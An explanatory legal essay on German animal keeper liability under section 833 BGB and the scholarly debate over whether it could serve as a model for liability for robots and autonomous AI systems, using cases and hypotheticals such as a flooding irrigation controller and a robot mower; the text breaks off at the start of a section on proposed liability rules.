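# German animal keeper liability (section 833 BGB) as a model for liability for autonomous systems

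## What must an animal keeper pay for under German law?

Section 833 of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) determines who pays when an animal injures someone or damages their property. The keeper of a pet must pay even if they did nothing wrong, but a farmer whose cow causes the same injury can avoid paying by proving that he took proper care. The rule has been in the code since 1900 and took its present form in 1908. For most of that time it mattered mainly to dog owners, farmers, riders and their insurers. More recently, German lawyers have asked whether it could serve as a model for robots and AI systems, which can also cause harm through behaviour that nobody in charge of them chose or could reliably predict.

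### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

Much of that debate is about which of three kinds of liability should apply. The ordinary kind is liability for fault. Under the general provision, section 823 BGB, victims receive compensation only if they prove that the defendant acted deliberately or carelessly. With presumed fault, carelessness is still the reason for liability, but to avoid liability the defendant must prove that they took due care or that due care would not have prevented the harm. Teaching materials from Universität Würzburg place several provisions of the code in this group, including the liability of parents who fail to supervise their children (section 832) and the second sentence of section 833.

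Under strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung), whoever runs a permitted but dangerous activity pays for the harm that the danger causes, however careful they were. In *Ungeklärte Fragen im Rahmen des § 833 BGB*, von Danwitz (2016) gives the usual justification for applying this rule to animals: the danger is tolerable only if outsiders can count on compensation, and someone hurt by a frightened elephant should not have to accept the injury as an ordinary risk of life.

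If nobody can establish what went wrong, the victim loses under ordinary fault liability but wins under presumed fault. If the defendant can prove exemplary care, the victim loses under both and recovers damages only under strict liability.

### What the keeper of a pet must pay for

The strict rule in sentence 1 of section 833 requires "the person who keeps the animal" to compensate for the damage if the animal kills or injures a human being or damages a thing (English translation from the legal website LawEuro).

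The keeper (Halter) is the person who has the power to decide over the animal, pays its costs in their own interest and bears the economic risk of losing it. Charlotte Schippers quotes this definition, given in 1988 by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), in an article for law students. The keeper need not be the owner. Citing Gerhard Wagner's commentary on the code, Schippers writes that the law chooses the keeper because whoever controls the animal should have an incentive to keep it from doing harm. Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* (2026), a legal briefing for people who release animals into the landscape, breaks the test down into who decides what happens to the animal and how it lives, who benefits from it, and who pays for its food and insurance. The power to decide must be lasting, so a dog sitter or a vet does not become the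 keeper. A company can be a keeper, and an animal can have several keepers at once. A keeper remains the keeper if the animal escapes.

Someone who contracts to look after an animal for its keeper is a guardian (Tieraufseher) under section 834 and is liable for presumed fault. The keeper remains liable too. In a 2014 BGH case, a man left his dog at a boarding kennel for ten days, and the woman who ran the kennel sued him because the dog bit her. The court held that her taking over the dog's supervision did not exclude his strict liability to her.

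An animal keeper is liable under section 833 only for harm to life and limb, property and other rights in things, according to *§ 833 BGB*, a teaching outline by Bezzenberger (2007). A shopkeeper whose window is broken by a loose bull therefore has a claim under the section, but one who only loses a morning's trade because the bull is standing in the street does not. For bodily injury, the keeper must pay for treatment and for pain and suffering. The wording of section 833 contains no upper limit on damages and no duty to insure, whereas German law imposes both on keepers of motor vehicles.

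Courts also require, though the statute's text does not, that the harm result from animal danger (Tiergefahr), which the BGH's *Tierhalterhaftung* (2017) describes as unpredictable and independent behaviour in keeping with the animal's nature. The standard reference is a judgment of 6 July 1976, published as BGHZ 67, 129. An article on liability for unwanted mating, *Der unerwünschte Deckakt im Sinne des Haftungsrechts*, cites that judgment for the principle that the harm must stem from the animal's unpredictability. Drawing on the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, it qualifies this principle by adding that animals do not act arbitrarily but respond in an ordered way to outside stimuli. The animal is dangerous in the legal sense because its keeper cannot predict the response.

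The threshold for animal danger is low. According to the 2014 judgment, animal danger is absent when none of the animal's own energy contributes to the event. The Lifescape briefing gives the example of carriage horses that merely follow the coachman's instructions. A horse that kicks the vet during treatment does count as animal danger.

A BGH judgment of 11 June 2024 narrowed that defence further. In the facts as Universität des Saarlandes retells them for a student exercise, a man's daughter was walking his dog on a field path with its long lead trailing loose. The dog and another woman's dog ran to a mouse hole in high grass, and the woman went after them to drive them off. When the daughter called her father's dog back, it obeyed, and the lead caught the woman's leg and pulled her over. The BGH still found animal danger, so obeying a command does not make an animal a mere tool. Bendes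 and Moussaoui explain in *Sturz durch Hundeleine* that the call set the dog running, but the caller had no influence on its path, speed or force, and the dog could not recognise the lead as a hazard. *Urteil* (2025), from the insurance company uniVersa, reports that the court sided with the woman's health insurer, which had demanded 11,639 euros in treatment costs from the keeper.

A keeper can be liable even if the animal touches no one. In *Anleinpflicht für Hunde* (2026), a ruling of the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg), a chihuahua off its lead ran towards a heavily pregnant woman in a park. She backed away a few metres, fell and broke her upper arm. The court based its award on the breach of the park's leash rule, but added that the keeper was unquestionably liable under section 833 too. It made no difference whether the dog was friendly, because a walker cannot be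 sure of judging a dog's behaviour correctly.

Section 254 BGB reduces a claim to the extent that the victim's fault contributed to the harm. In the same case, the trial court put 80 per cent of the blame on the woman for running from a dog that showed no aggression, but on appeal she received the full 1,500 euros for pain and suffering. The appeal court held that evasive action normally counts against the victim only if its risks are recognisably out of all proportion to the danger from the dog, and that the keeper must prove such fault.

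People rarely lose their claim just because they knowingly went near an animal. In March 2009, the BGH ruled that a vet kept his claim after a horse kicked him while he was taking its temperature, and that only his own mistake in handling the horse could reduce it (summarised by DGUV, 2009, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers). The BGH's *Tierhalterhaftung* (2013) likewise treats riding a horse without permission as possible contributory fault, not as a bar to liability.

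A victim who was not at fault can still receive less compensation if they keep a dangerous thing themselves. Rüfner (2011), in *Gesetzliche Schuldverhältnisse*, calls this quasi-contributory fault. When two dogs scuffle and one bites the other's keeper, the BGH's *Hundehalterhaftung bei Bissverletzung* (2016) allows a reduction in damages for the danger posed by the victim's own dog, unless the biting dog's keeper breached a duty of care.

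### The exception for working animals

Sentence 2 replaces strict liability with presumed fault if the animal is a domestic animal that serves the keeper's occupation, economic activity or subsistence. Lawyers call such an animal a working animal (Nutztier) and every other kept animal a luxury animal.

Whether an animal is domestic depends on its species and on common understanding in Germany. Red deer in a commercial deer park are wild animals, so the park's owner is strictly liable even though he keeps them for profit. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart applied the test to camels in 2018, in a case that Schippers discusses. Barking dogs had frightened two camels on a guided ride, and a customer fell on her head. The farm's owner pointed out that people had domesticated camels long ago. The court replied that this had not happened in Germany, where camels are still rare. Common understanding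 can change over time, and the court gave the guinea pig as an example of an animal for which it had changed.

Whether an animal meets the second requirement depends on the general purpose for which the keeper holds it, not on what it was doing at the time of the accident. Cattle, guide dogs and shepherds' dogs qualify. In the BGH's *Tierhalterhaftung* (2010), the exception did not cover Ronny, a horse kept by a non-profit association for therapeutic riding. A woman with a disability was taking a riding lesson when Ronny stopped abruptly out of a canter, and she fell and fractured a vertebra. The association argued that providing therapy was its occupation, but the court held that the exception covers a non-profit body only if it uses its horses for gain on the scale of a business. A charity can therefore be worse off than a commercial stable. The court also refused to blame the woman for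 riding despite her disability, which was the reason the association offered her lessons.

A wish to make money is not enough either. In the 2017 judgment, a minibus hit a pregnant mare that had escaped onto a main road. Her keeper worked full-time at a dairy and said that he bred horses on the side. The BGH required at least the outline of a realistic prospect of long-term profit, and noted that his own papers showed only losses so far. Unlike some lower courts, it did not require the animals to provide a substantial part of the keeper's income.

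A keeper who meets both requirements still has to prove due care, or prove that the harm would have happened anyway. A BGH judgment of 30 June 2009, reprinted in full in DGUV (2009), shows how demanding this is. Five young cattle broke out of a farmer's paddock in October. He caught four, but the fifth ran onto a road and collided with a car, causing damage that the driver put at 5,441.46 euros. The lower courts dismissed the claim without settling whether the fence was sound, because an expert had testified that a panicking animal would have gone through even a perfect fence.

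The BGH set that decision aside. The same expert had also explained that a frightened herd normally calms down by running if the pasture is large enough, and this paddock was small. The farmer had left the cattle there for about a week, including the pregnant two-year-old that caused the crash, although he knew that younger animals frighten more easily. Choosing that paddock could therefore have been careless. He still had a duty of care after the cattle escaped, so the lower court also had to examine whether calling the police immediately would have prevented the collision. A keeper who argues that care would have made no difference must address every precaution he could have taken, not only the fence.

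In the mare's case, the court said that keepers need not guard against every conceivable danger and may rely on customary safeguards that people in the field regard as sufficient. But it doubted that the electric tape around the paddock had been enough, because an official Bavarian guide recommended a solid fence with tape as an addition. Both cases went back to the lower courts, so the decisions establish the standard of proof but leave open whether the two keepers met it.

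### Why the legislator added the exception

The original code had no such privilege. Out of concern for public safety, Parliament had made keepers of domestic animals strictly liable, like all other animal keepers. Soon after the code came into force, opponents of the rule, especially farming interests, began to campaign against it, and an Act of 30 May 1908 added sentence 2. According to the BGH's account in the cattle case, the official purpose was to protect small farmers and tradespeople, who often had gaps in their insurance and could be hit very hard by a single accident.

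Little of that rationale still applies. The court itself conceded that draught animals have almost disappeared from farms, that small businesses no longer depend on animals, and that keepers now customarily carry insurance. Many commentators want to delete the sentence. According to Schippers, Wagner objects that a commercial keeper usually controls the animal better than a private person and can more easily pass on the cost, so it is hard to see why the commercial keeper should be the one to get the easier rule. Critics make a similar point against copying the exception for machines.

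The legislature did not adopt these proposals when it reformed the law of obligations in 2001 and the law of damages in 2002. The BGH held that the exception does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equality. That guarantee rules out arbitrary distinctions, and favouring people who depend on animals for their living is not arbitrary, even if a better rule is available. The court also pointed to the strict proof that working keepers must provide, which in practice narrows the gap between the two sentences of section 833.

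### The same dog under both sentences

Suppose that a dog runs across a cycle path and knocks down a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's wrist and wrecking the bicycle. Assume first that the dog is a family pet whose lead snapped because of a defect that nobody could have noticed. The family members are its keepers because they make the decisions about the dog and pay for it. The dog injured the cyclist and damaged property by bolting on its own impulse, which is a plain case of animal danger. The family must therefore pay for the treatment, the bicycle and the pain, despite the hidden defect in the lead. They can reduce the sum only by proving that the cyclist was partly at fault, for example by riding after dark without lights.

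If the dog instead belongs to a shepherd and herds his sheep, the conditions of sentence 1 are still met, but sentence 2 lets him try to prove that he took due care, because the dog is a domestic animal that serves its keeper's occupation. He shows that he had trained the dog well, that it had never run at anyone before, that he was working it at a sensible distance from the path and that he called it back at once. If this satisfies the court, he pays nothing, and the cyclist bears the cost of the wrist and the bicycle. If doubts remain about any precaution that might have prevented the accident, for instance because no one can say how far from the path the dog was working, the shepherd pays as the family did.

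## Could a court apply section 833 to an autonomous system today?

A court probably could not apply the strict rule in sentence 1 to an autonomous system, and no German court appears to have done so. Because a robot is not an animal, a court could hold its operator (the person or firm that runs the system and decides how it is used) liable under this rule only by analogy, and German courts have long refused to extend strict liability by analogy. Writers who favour the comparison have mostly addressed their arguments to the legislature. It is less settled whether a court could extend the presumption of fault in sentence 2 to such systems.

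### The argument for extension

The argument has three premises. First, an autonomous system that learns or reacts to its surroundings may cause harm through behaviour that neither its maker nor its user specified or could reliably foresee. Lawyers call this the autonomy risk. Second, section 833 already allocates a risk of this sort by making the person who keeps an animal for their own benefit liable for harm caused by its unpredictable behaviour. Third, the operator of an autonomous system is in the keeper's position, because the operator brings the system into contact with other people, benefits from it and can switch it off. If all three premises hold, the operator should be liable on the same terms as the keeper.

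Ruth Janal, a law professor in Berlin, developed a version of this argument in a chapter of *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016), edited by Sabine Gless and Kurt Seelmann. Her example is a garden irrigation controller. It reads sensors for sunlight, temperature, humidity, wind and soil, fetches the forecast from the nearest weather station, calculates how much water the plants need and switches the sprinklers on and off. It might also learn from its owner's habits. If she regularly turns the water off on sunny evenings to eat on the terrace, the controller could start to schedule watering around those meals.

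While the owner is away on a four-week holiday, the system floods the neighbour's land and badly damages a building. A sensor may have failed, the software may have contained an error, or the forecast may have been wrong. The owner's toddler may have tapped on the app on her phone, or a teenager may have hacked the controller because the owner had not installed a security update. The neighbour usually cannot tell which of these happened, so the obvious course is to claim against the owner.

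Janal thinks his claim should succeed whether or not the owner was careless. She relies on the old maxim *eius damnum, cuius commodum* (whoever has the benefit should bear the loss). People who delegate work can do more than they could alone, and it would be odd to make the owner answer for a gardener's mistakes but not for those of a device doing the same job.

An objection to this comes from France, where the keeper of almost any thing is strictly liable. French courts define the keeper as the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing, and some French authors infer that nobody has the necessary control over a thing that steers itself. Janal replies that intelligent agents remain under human direction, as animals do, and that a possible loss of control does not in itself rule out liability. Her clearest proof is animal keeping, since nobody practically controls a rider's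 horse that has bolted, yet its keeper is liable for the harm it causes. This answers the objection, but it does not establish that German law already makes operators strictly liable. Janal does not suggest that it does, because she is asking how the legislature should design the law.

### Putting the machine in the animal's place

Section 833 can apply to autonomous systems only if each of its elements has a counterpart. The animal has the most obvious one, the autonomous system itself, but someone must then decide which systems count. Janal would base this on how autonomous the software is rather than on how physically dangerous the device is. German law has chosen not to impose general strict liability for things, and a test based on physical danger alone would circumvent that choice. Under her test, it also doesn't matter whether the irrigation software runs on the box in the garden or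 in the cloud. The drawback is that autonomy comes in degrees and she sets no threshold, whereas courts seldom have difficulty deciding whether something is an animal.

A court applying section 833 to an autonomous system would treat the operator as the keeper. The test that Schippers quotes for animals (power to decide, own interest, costs and risk of loss) easily fits the garden owner. For devices, Janal defines the keeper as the person who has physical power over the device and uses it in their own interest. That person can lose technical control while the device stays where it is, because the software behaves unexpectedly or because a hacker or service provider takes over. Janal would hold the keeper liable even then, since this is a typical danger of using such a device and the keeper can still cut the power supply.

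This is stricter on hacking than the rule for cars. A car's keeper is normally not liable if someone takes the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, unless the keeper's own fault made that possible.

Software that controls no separate object, such as a bidding agent for online auctions, has no physical keeper. Treating the owner of the storage medium as the keeper would be arbitrary, especially with cloud computing. Janal therefore bases liability on the power to steer the agent, much as liability for human assistants depends on who gives them instructions. This power will often lie with the developer, or with the company that updates the agent and supplies it with data, even if other people use its functions. If two parties have this power, both may be liable for the whole loss, as two keepers of one animal can be. Janal admits that steering power will be hard to define in detail.

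Even a clear answer would be of limited use for an analogy to section 833, because the section compensates only for personal injury and damage to things. It would not cover a purely financial loss that a bidding agent caused a stranger, whoever the agent's keeper was.

The remaining requirement is animal danger, for which Janal's counterpart is autonomy danger (Autonomiegefahr). It materialises when a system fails to carry out an action as the standards of ordinary dealings require, whether because of its programming, an unforeseen learning effect or faulty data. Courts would at first use human abilities as a guide, but careful human conduct would be only the minimum, and the system would also have to meet the current state of science and technology. Janal leaves open whether the state of the art at the time of purchase is decisive or whether operators must keep their systems up to date.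 To help the victim, she suggests that the keeper should have to prove that autonomy danger played no part in the harm.

Janal's definition of the autonomy danger differs somewhat from animal danger. A keeper is liable for harm done by a friendly dog that runs up to a stranger, even if the dog meets every standard for dogs. Under Janal's definition, a delivery robot that met every standard and still knocked someone down would not have realised the autonomy danger. Her rule is narrower than section 833 in this respect and resembles liability for a defective product. It is also broader than the autonomy risk in one respect, since an ordinary programming error is enough.

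### Why courts leave strict liability to the legislature

A court may apply a statute by analogy if the law has an unintended gap and the interests at stake are comparable to those in the cases the statute covers. The courts have generally refused to extend strict liability by analogy because it is an exception in a system based on fault. In *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, Forster and Rieder (2021) trace this refusal to the Reichsgericht, the BGH's predecessor, and to the BGH's decision in BGHZ 55, 229. They conclude that victims of autonomous machines cannot rely on section 833. This conclusion favors their own proposal to give robots a limited legal personality, but the case law supports it.

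A working-group report on digital technology and private law from Justiz NRW, the justice administration of North Rhine-Westphalia, gives some history and a second reason. The code of 1900 contained only one case of strict liability, for animals, because its drafters considered such liability alien to their system. The legislature then added others by statute, including motor vehicles in 1909, aircraft in 1922 and, later in the century, nuclear installations, genetic engineering and medicines. Under what lawyers call the enumeration principle (Enumerationsprinzip), strict liability exists only where a statute lists it. People who must pay without being at fault particularly need to know about their liability beforehand so that they can take out insurance.

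The argument that strict liability is an exception has weakened somewhat as the list of exceptions has grown. The argument from insurance has not, because a judgment extending section 833 would also apply to a garden owner who bought her controller years earlier and had no reason to think she needed insurance for it.

Some scholars disagree with the courts. According to Forster and Rieder, Johannes Hager, in the Staudinger commentary on the code, would allow an analogy to an individual provision. On that view, a judge could extend one existing rule to a closely similar case but could not create a general strict liability for dangerous technology. Herbert Zech also thinks an analogy to section 833 is possible under current law, although he rejects it. Gerhard Wagner and Christian Förster, who have both written leading commentaries, agree with the courts. So does Mayrhofer, whose dissertation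 *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023) compares liability for humans, animals and machines. She defends the enumeration principle and makes no exception for animal keepers.

A court that followed Hager would still have to find an unintended gap in the law. The drafters of 1900 plainly gave no thought to learning software, but later legislatures did consider automation. Justiz NRW notes that when the legislature regulated highly and fully automated driving, it considered the existing liability of keepers and drivers sufficient and doubled the maximum sums payable. Its silence about other machines is therefore hard to treat as an oversight. The constitution does not require a court to apply section 833 either, because liability for fault is normally enough to satisfy the state's duty to protect people from harm.

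The interests would have to be comparable too. Justiz NRW accepts the operator as a suitable person to bear strict liability, because the operator acquires and maintains the source of danger. But it requires a "special danger", which autonomy alone does not create. Whether a system poses one depends on where it is used, how much damage it can do, and to whom or what. The report also finds that the principle of matching benefit and risk does little to narrow down which operators should be liable without fault, because almost everyone who runs a machine benefits from it. This weakens a central part of the argument for extending section 833.

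The working group saw no need for new strict liability for medical devices, partly because the systems expected at the time were self-contained and broadly traceable. But it thought products that keep learning in use might raise a different problem.

Animal cases may still help work out the details of a future rule. The driver of a car has no strict-liability claim against its keeper, but the BGH has held a horse's keeper liable even to a rider who borrowed the horse as a favour. Justiz NRW explains that a driver can largely control the dangers of a car, while even a practised rider cannot do so with a horse. The user of an autonomous system resembles the rider, so strict liability for such systems should normally protect users as well as bystanders, including the person who holds the key to a self-driving car.

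### What the supporters wanted

Discussions of section 833 and robots often fail to distinguish between whether a court may extend the rule today and whether a new statute should copy it. Forster and Rieder treat these as separate questions. On the second, they list Peter Bräutigam, Thomas Klindt and Olaf Sosnitza as in favour, Susanne Horner and Markus Kaulartz as reserved, and Georg Borges and Malte Grützmacher as opposed. Other lists count Horner, Kaulartz and Borges among the supporters.

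An author can be dissatisfied with fault liability without wanting section 833 to replace it. Horner and Kaulartz, whom Justiz NRW cites at length, argue that the more independently a system acts, the less appropriate it is to blame the user for the harmful act, because the user could neither foresee nor steer it. That is a reason to look for another rule, but it does not establish which one. According to a note in Gless and Seelmann, Borges published an article in 2016 on why a statute should provide for no-fault liability for self-driving cars, a view that is compatible with rejecting the animal model.

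Gunther Teubner, Jan-Erik Schirmer and others debate whether the machine itself should have legal status, which is a separate proposal. Mayrhofer cites Günther, whose 2016 book on robots and legal responsibility often appears in this context, among authors who examine whether the rules for humans and animals carry over to machines. The same footnote cites Grützmacher, who opposed the animal model, so the citation is not evidence that Günther supports it.

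### Could a court borrow only the presumption of fault?

The courts' reasons for refusing an analogy are weaker for sentence 2, because extending a presumption of fault would not make anyone liable without fault. Justiz NRW explains such presumptions partly by the fact that the defendant usually has better access to the facts that reveal carelessness. This is true of the garden owner, who knows whether she installed the update or ignored an error message. The Justiz NRW report nevertheless does not recommend a presumption for all autonomous systems and proposes deciding product by product. Mayrhofer also treats an analogy to sentence 2 as a question of proof, separate from any new strict liability.

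Borrowing sentence 2 alone would be awkward, however, because it is a privilege for keepers who would otherwise be strictly liable, and it applies only to working animals. If a court copied the working-use condition, it would presume fault against a company with a delivery robot, while the victim of a privately owned robot would still have to prove fault. This would reverse the rule for animals, under which private keepers face the stricter liability. If the court dropped the condition, it would be hard to say what remained of the analogy.

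A presumption would also not cover the whole autonomy risk. Justiz NRW expects operators to remain responsible for choosing a system suited to the task, putting it into operation properly, installing necessary updates and watching for safety-relevant anomalies. An operator who can document all this rebuts the presumption, and the victim then bears the loss caused by the machine's unexpected behavior.

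In the irrigation case, the neighbour may not need section 833. Escaping water can do so much damage that German courts already demand close supervision of washing machines and water inlets, and Janal concludes that the absent garden owner breached her duty of care under section 823. Janal dislikes this route because courts would have to decide the extent of the duty case by case, and most lay people can do little to supervise software beyond noticing error messages and obvious malfunctions. The device is also meant to work without its owner present. A duty to stay and watch it would often amount to strict liability in practice. If the owner only had to check it occasionally, the neighbour would bear the loss from a failure that no check would have caught.

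## Is an autonomous system enough like an animal?

A court probably cannot extend section 833 to autonomous systems, but the legislature could. Whether it should do so depends partly on how far such systems resemble animals in the respects that justify holding the keeper liable. Critics of the comparison accept that both can behave unexpectedly but doubt that this similarity is enough.

### Who can control the risk?

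In his chapter in Gless and Seelmann, Herbert Zech argues for the comparison before doubting it. He writes that autonomy is mainly a characteristic of higher living beings, so there are clear parallels between autonomous robots and living beings, the most obvious being with keeping animals. Robots and animals are comparable because the behaviour of both is unforeseeable.

Zech explains that section 833 places this risk on the keeper because the keeper is closest to the source of danger and best able to influence the animal. A dog's keeper can train it, hold it on a lead and learn what frightens it. According to Zech, someone who uses an autonomous robot lacks this influence, and a consumer can do little about the autonomy risk beyond deciding whether to use a robot at all. Only the manufacturer can try to steer and limit the robot's behaviour, including any new behaviour it develops, through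 programming. Zech therefore regards the risk as a typical product risk. He concludes that animal keeper liability, which he already considers a very problematic part of the German system, does not really fit.

The manufacturer's influence also lasts longer than a breeder's. Unlike a breeder, who cannot correct the temperament of every puppy already sold, a manufacturer can send a new program to all its mowers in one night. Zech reports that manufacturers in 2016 usually allowed changes to a system's rules of behaviour only after checking them, for example in a central software update.

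This objection is strongest for a device that is sold finished and that its owner can do little more than switch on and off. It is weaker where the operator helps to shape the system's behaviour. Zech (2020) makes this point himself in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, though he does not return to the comparison with animals. Machine learning reduces the programmer's influence and gives more to the person who trains the system. An operator who takes over the training therefore has more control over the risk than an operator of conventional software, whose behaviour depends only on the manufacturer's programming. Zech also expects a gap between operators with special knowledge of the risks, such as companies that run fleets of automated vehicles, and other operators.

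Operators can also restrict a system without training it. A warehouse can confine a robot to certain aisles and cap its speed, and a firm that uses a software agent can decide which accounts and files the agent may open. Like a fence, these restrictions limit the damage the system can do, but they do not make its behaviour easier to predict. Discussing carelessness in his earlier chapter, Zech thought that, on the knowledge available in 2016, using an autonomous robot was generally a breach of duty because nobody could adequately assess or control the risk. He made an exception for operators who reduce the risk, for instance by enclosing the robot or monitoring it continuously.

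Consumers can also have some control, for example over cars. In the same volume, Christian Armbrüster discusses a fatal Tesla crash in the United States, in which the car's software mistook the high white side of a trailer for an overhead road sign and did not brake fully. He thinks the most likely ground for blaming the driver would be the failure to intervene, since Tesla points out that Autopilot does not make the car self-driving. But this control requires constant attention, which buyers of robot mowers hope to avoid.

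An operator with a lot of influence over a system may also no longer resemble a keeper. Mayrhofer classes users who train a system as manufacturers under the Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz), alongside developers. Training by operators contradicts Zech's claim that only the manufacturer can influence the autonomy risk, but it may still support his conclusion that product liability should cover that risk.

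In connected systems, someone other than the operator or manufacturer may make the decisive mistake. Zech gives the example of a self-driving car that calculates its movements from data supplied by other vehicles or by a platform. If the data are wrong, the victim can easily identify the car's operator but perhaps not the careless supplier. Strict liability for the operator alone would then give the supplier little reason to take more care. Section 833 offers no guidance here, because animals do not rely on data supplied by third parties.

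Operators also influence the risk when they choose a system. If some systems behave more safely than others, an operator who compares them before buying is like someone choosing between a placid dog and an aggressive one. But consumers often cannot tell how a finished device will behave or which software it runs on.

Strict liability can influence whether a consumer uses the machine, even if that is the consumer's only real choice. Zech himself explains in 2016 that fault liability encourages people to take care, while strict liability also makes them consider whether an activity is worth its risks. An owner who must pay for injuries regardless of care has a reason to do without a machine of little use. In 2020 he adds that contracts between manufacturers and users can pass such incentives on, as could happen if buyers pay less for machines that expose them to claims. Section 833 also does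 not require control at the moment of the accident, as Janal's example of the bolting horse shows. Zech's objection is to the animal model, and he considers other forms of strict liability for operators separately.

### One robot mower, two owners

Suppose the legislature copied both sentences of section 833 and replaced "animal" with "autonomous system". A robot mower is cutting a front lawn when a neighbour's child runs onto the grass. The mower has stopped for people many times, but this time it turns towards the child and cuts her foot. An expert finds no missed update, damaged sensor or misuse.

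If the mower belongs to the household, it is the counterpart of a family dog. The household decides when the mower runs, pays for it and benefits from it, so the household must pay for the child's treatment and pain, even though it took every precaution anyone could have expected.

Suppose the household had instead hired a landscaping firm, which brought its own mower of the same model. The firm is the keeper, and because the mower serves its business, it may try to prove that it took due care. It produces records showing that it chose a tested model, installed every update, checked the sensors that morning and asked the household to keep people off the lawn. If this satisfies the court, the firm pays nothing, and the child has to seek compensation from the manufacturer or bear the loss.

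The proof would not be easy. In the case of the escaped cattle, the BGH expected the farmer to account for every precaution he could have taken, so a court might ask why no employee stayed near the mower. But a firm with a good answer would still avoid liability for an injury that the household would have to pay for.

Wagner and Zech both argued in 2020 that a rule for autonomous systems should not copy this exception. Wagner's criticism of the exception for animals also applies to the mower, because a firm can spread its insurance premium over all its customers, while a household has to bear its premium alone. Zech argued that operators with better technical knowledge have more control over the risk, and that professional operators are more likely to have this knowledge. The exception would therefore relieve professional operators of strict liability, although his objection about control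 applies least to them, and keep it for consumers, to whom the objection applies most.

It would also reverse the position under current fault law, where a household is more likely than a firm to escape liability. In a chapter in Gless and Seelmann, Zech expects courts to demand little of non-commercial users, who would be liable only for breaching duties specific to robots, such as installing the manufacturer's updates. Commercial operators may also have to train staff and maintain their machines.

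The original reason for the exception, protecting small businesses with gaps in their insurance, does not justify extending it to autonomous systems either. A gardener with a single robot might be in a similar position, but affordable insurance would protect him without leaving the child uncompensated.

The distinction between luxury and working animals has some support. Mayrhofer calls the danger from luxury animals "unnecessary" and rejects a uniform solution for all animals. This reasoning is hard to transfer to the mower, which does the same job for either owner. The word "domestic" would also cause problems. Under the test the Stuttgart court applied to camels, a familiar robot mower might qualify as domestic while a new type of delivery robot would not, even if the delivery robot were safer.

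Supporters of the animal model can copy the rule as it stood in 1900, without the exception, so that both the household and the firm would have to pay.

### Instinct, choice and human assistants

Wagner also objects that animals react by instinct, whereas autonomous systems choose between options. In his view, this makes such systems more like human assistants, for whom section 831 BGB already contains a rule.

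Hacker similarly observes in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* that AI systems adapt their actions instead of following rules fixed in advance, and that they can take on tasks that would otherwise fall to a person. When people work this independently for someone else, the law can often attribute their conduct to whoever they work for, which raises the question of whether the same should apply to machines.

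Section 831 concerns people who use an assistant (Verrichtungsgehilfe) for a task, as an employer uses an employee. The principal is liable if the assistant unlawfully causes harm while doing the task and the principal was careless in selecting, supervising or instructing the assistant. The assistant need not have been at fault. Courts presume that the principal was careless unless the principal proves otherwise. Hacker notes that the drafters of the code chose not to adopt *respondeat superior*, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was not at fault.

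Hacker's example of a cleaning robot shows what this would mean for machines. A cleaning company sends a robot to a customer's flat, where it navigates using a neural network. One table has a stand shaped like a tree trunk with branches. The robot mistakes the table for a tree further away, bumps into it and breaks a vase worth 500 euros. Nobody could have foreseen this specific error from the outside.

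Hacker uses the example mainly to discuss the customer's claims in contract, where a company is liable for its human assistants' fault as if the fault were the company's own (section 278). But suppose the vase belonged to a visitor who had no contract with the company. If section 831 applied by analogy, the company could show that it had chosen a suitable robot, set it up correctly and monitored its work. Ordinary supervision would not have revealed that the robot might mistake a table for a tree, so the visitor would probably receive nothing.

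Wagner accordingly concedes that section 831 would help victims little. Zech thinks an analogy is conceivable even if robots have no legal personality, but he also expects users to be able to exonerate themselves once legislation permits them to use autonomous robots. The same defence has long caused dissatisfaction in cases involving people, and Hacker explains that the courts have got round it for senior employees who act on their own responsibility. They treat these employees like the company's official representatives, for whom the company is liable without any such defence, but this approach would hardly cover a cleaning robot.

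Victims would be worse off if a machine harmed them than if a human assistant did. If a careless cleaner breaks a visitor's vase, the visitor can claim against the cleaner personally under section 823, even if the employer is not liable. A robot cannot owe damages or own anything from which to pay them.

Zech also considers comparing learning robots with children, because both acquire their behaviour over time. Parents are liable under section 832 for presumed fault, so on this model the operator could again escape liability by proving proper supervision. When courts decide how closely parents must supervise a child, they consider the child's growing ability and need to act independently. Zech doubts that there is a comparable public interest in letting robots learn.

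The line between instinct and choice is also less clear than Wagner's argument requires. Under section 833, a court asks whether an animal behaved unpredictably and independently, and need not establish what caused the behaviour. The BGH found animal danger even though the dog whose trailing lead brought down a woman on a field path was obeying a call. Selecting one of several options does not make a machine less dangerous to bystanders if its behaviour is as hard for its operator to predict as an animal's.

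Selecting between options also does not make a machine much like an employee. Writing about criminal law in Gless and Seelmann, Gerhard Seher argues that intelligent agents do not act in the legal sense, because legal norms cannot guide them as they guide people. He also argues that they cannot be guilty, because they are not free to act otherwise. A robot might correctly process an instruction to be careful near the vase, but it would make no sense to blame the robot for ignoring it. In the same volume, Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona set lower requirements for personhood and expect future AI to meet them. Zech's 2020 text avoids the issue by treating even complex systems as tools, since the law can assess and regulate how people use them without regarding them as actors.

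Mayrhofer compares humans, animals and machines on a common scale. She understands autonomy as independence, which comes in degrees and rests on the ability to perceive one's surroundings and to learn. She also compares the types of decision that can result, including faulty, unforeseeable and unexplainable ones. On this approach, instinct alone does not justify putting animals in a separate category. She makes strict liability depend on whether the danger is uncontrollable, and finds that animals pose such a danger but human autonomy does not.

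This test reverses Zech's objection by treating limited control as a reason for strict liability rather than against it. The result may also differ between machines. A cleaning robot that stays in its assigned rooms and stops on command is easier to control than a frightened horse. A system whose behaviour keeps changing in ways that neither training nor permissions can contain is more like the horse than like an employee.

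## Which liability rules have scholars proposed and lawmakers adopted?

Even if an operator's limited control over a machine is a reason for strict liability, a legislature still has to decide who should pay and whether to require insurance. Herbert Zech, Gerald Spindler and Gerhard Wagner, three of the German scholars most involved in this debate, base their answers on manufacturer liability, the liability rule for motor vehicles or, in Zech's case, eventually public accident insurance, rather than on section 833. EU lawmakers have tightened manufacturers' liability for defective products but left the operators of most autonomous systems liable only for fault.

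### Why a careful operator might still have to pay

The economic argument for strict liability is that it influences whether people engage in an activity at all, not only how carefully they do it. This matters when an activity remains dangerous despite due care.

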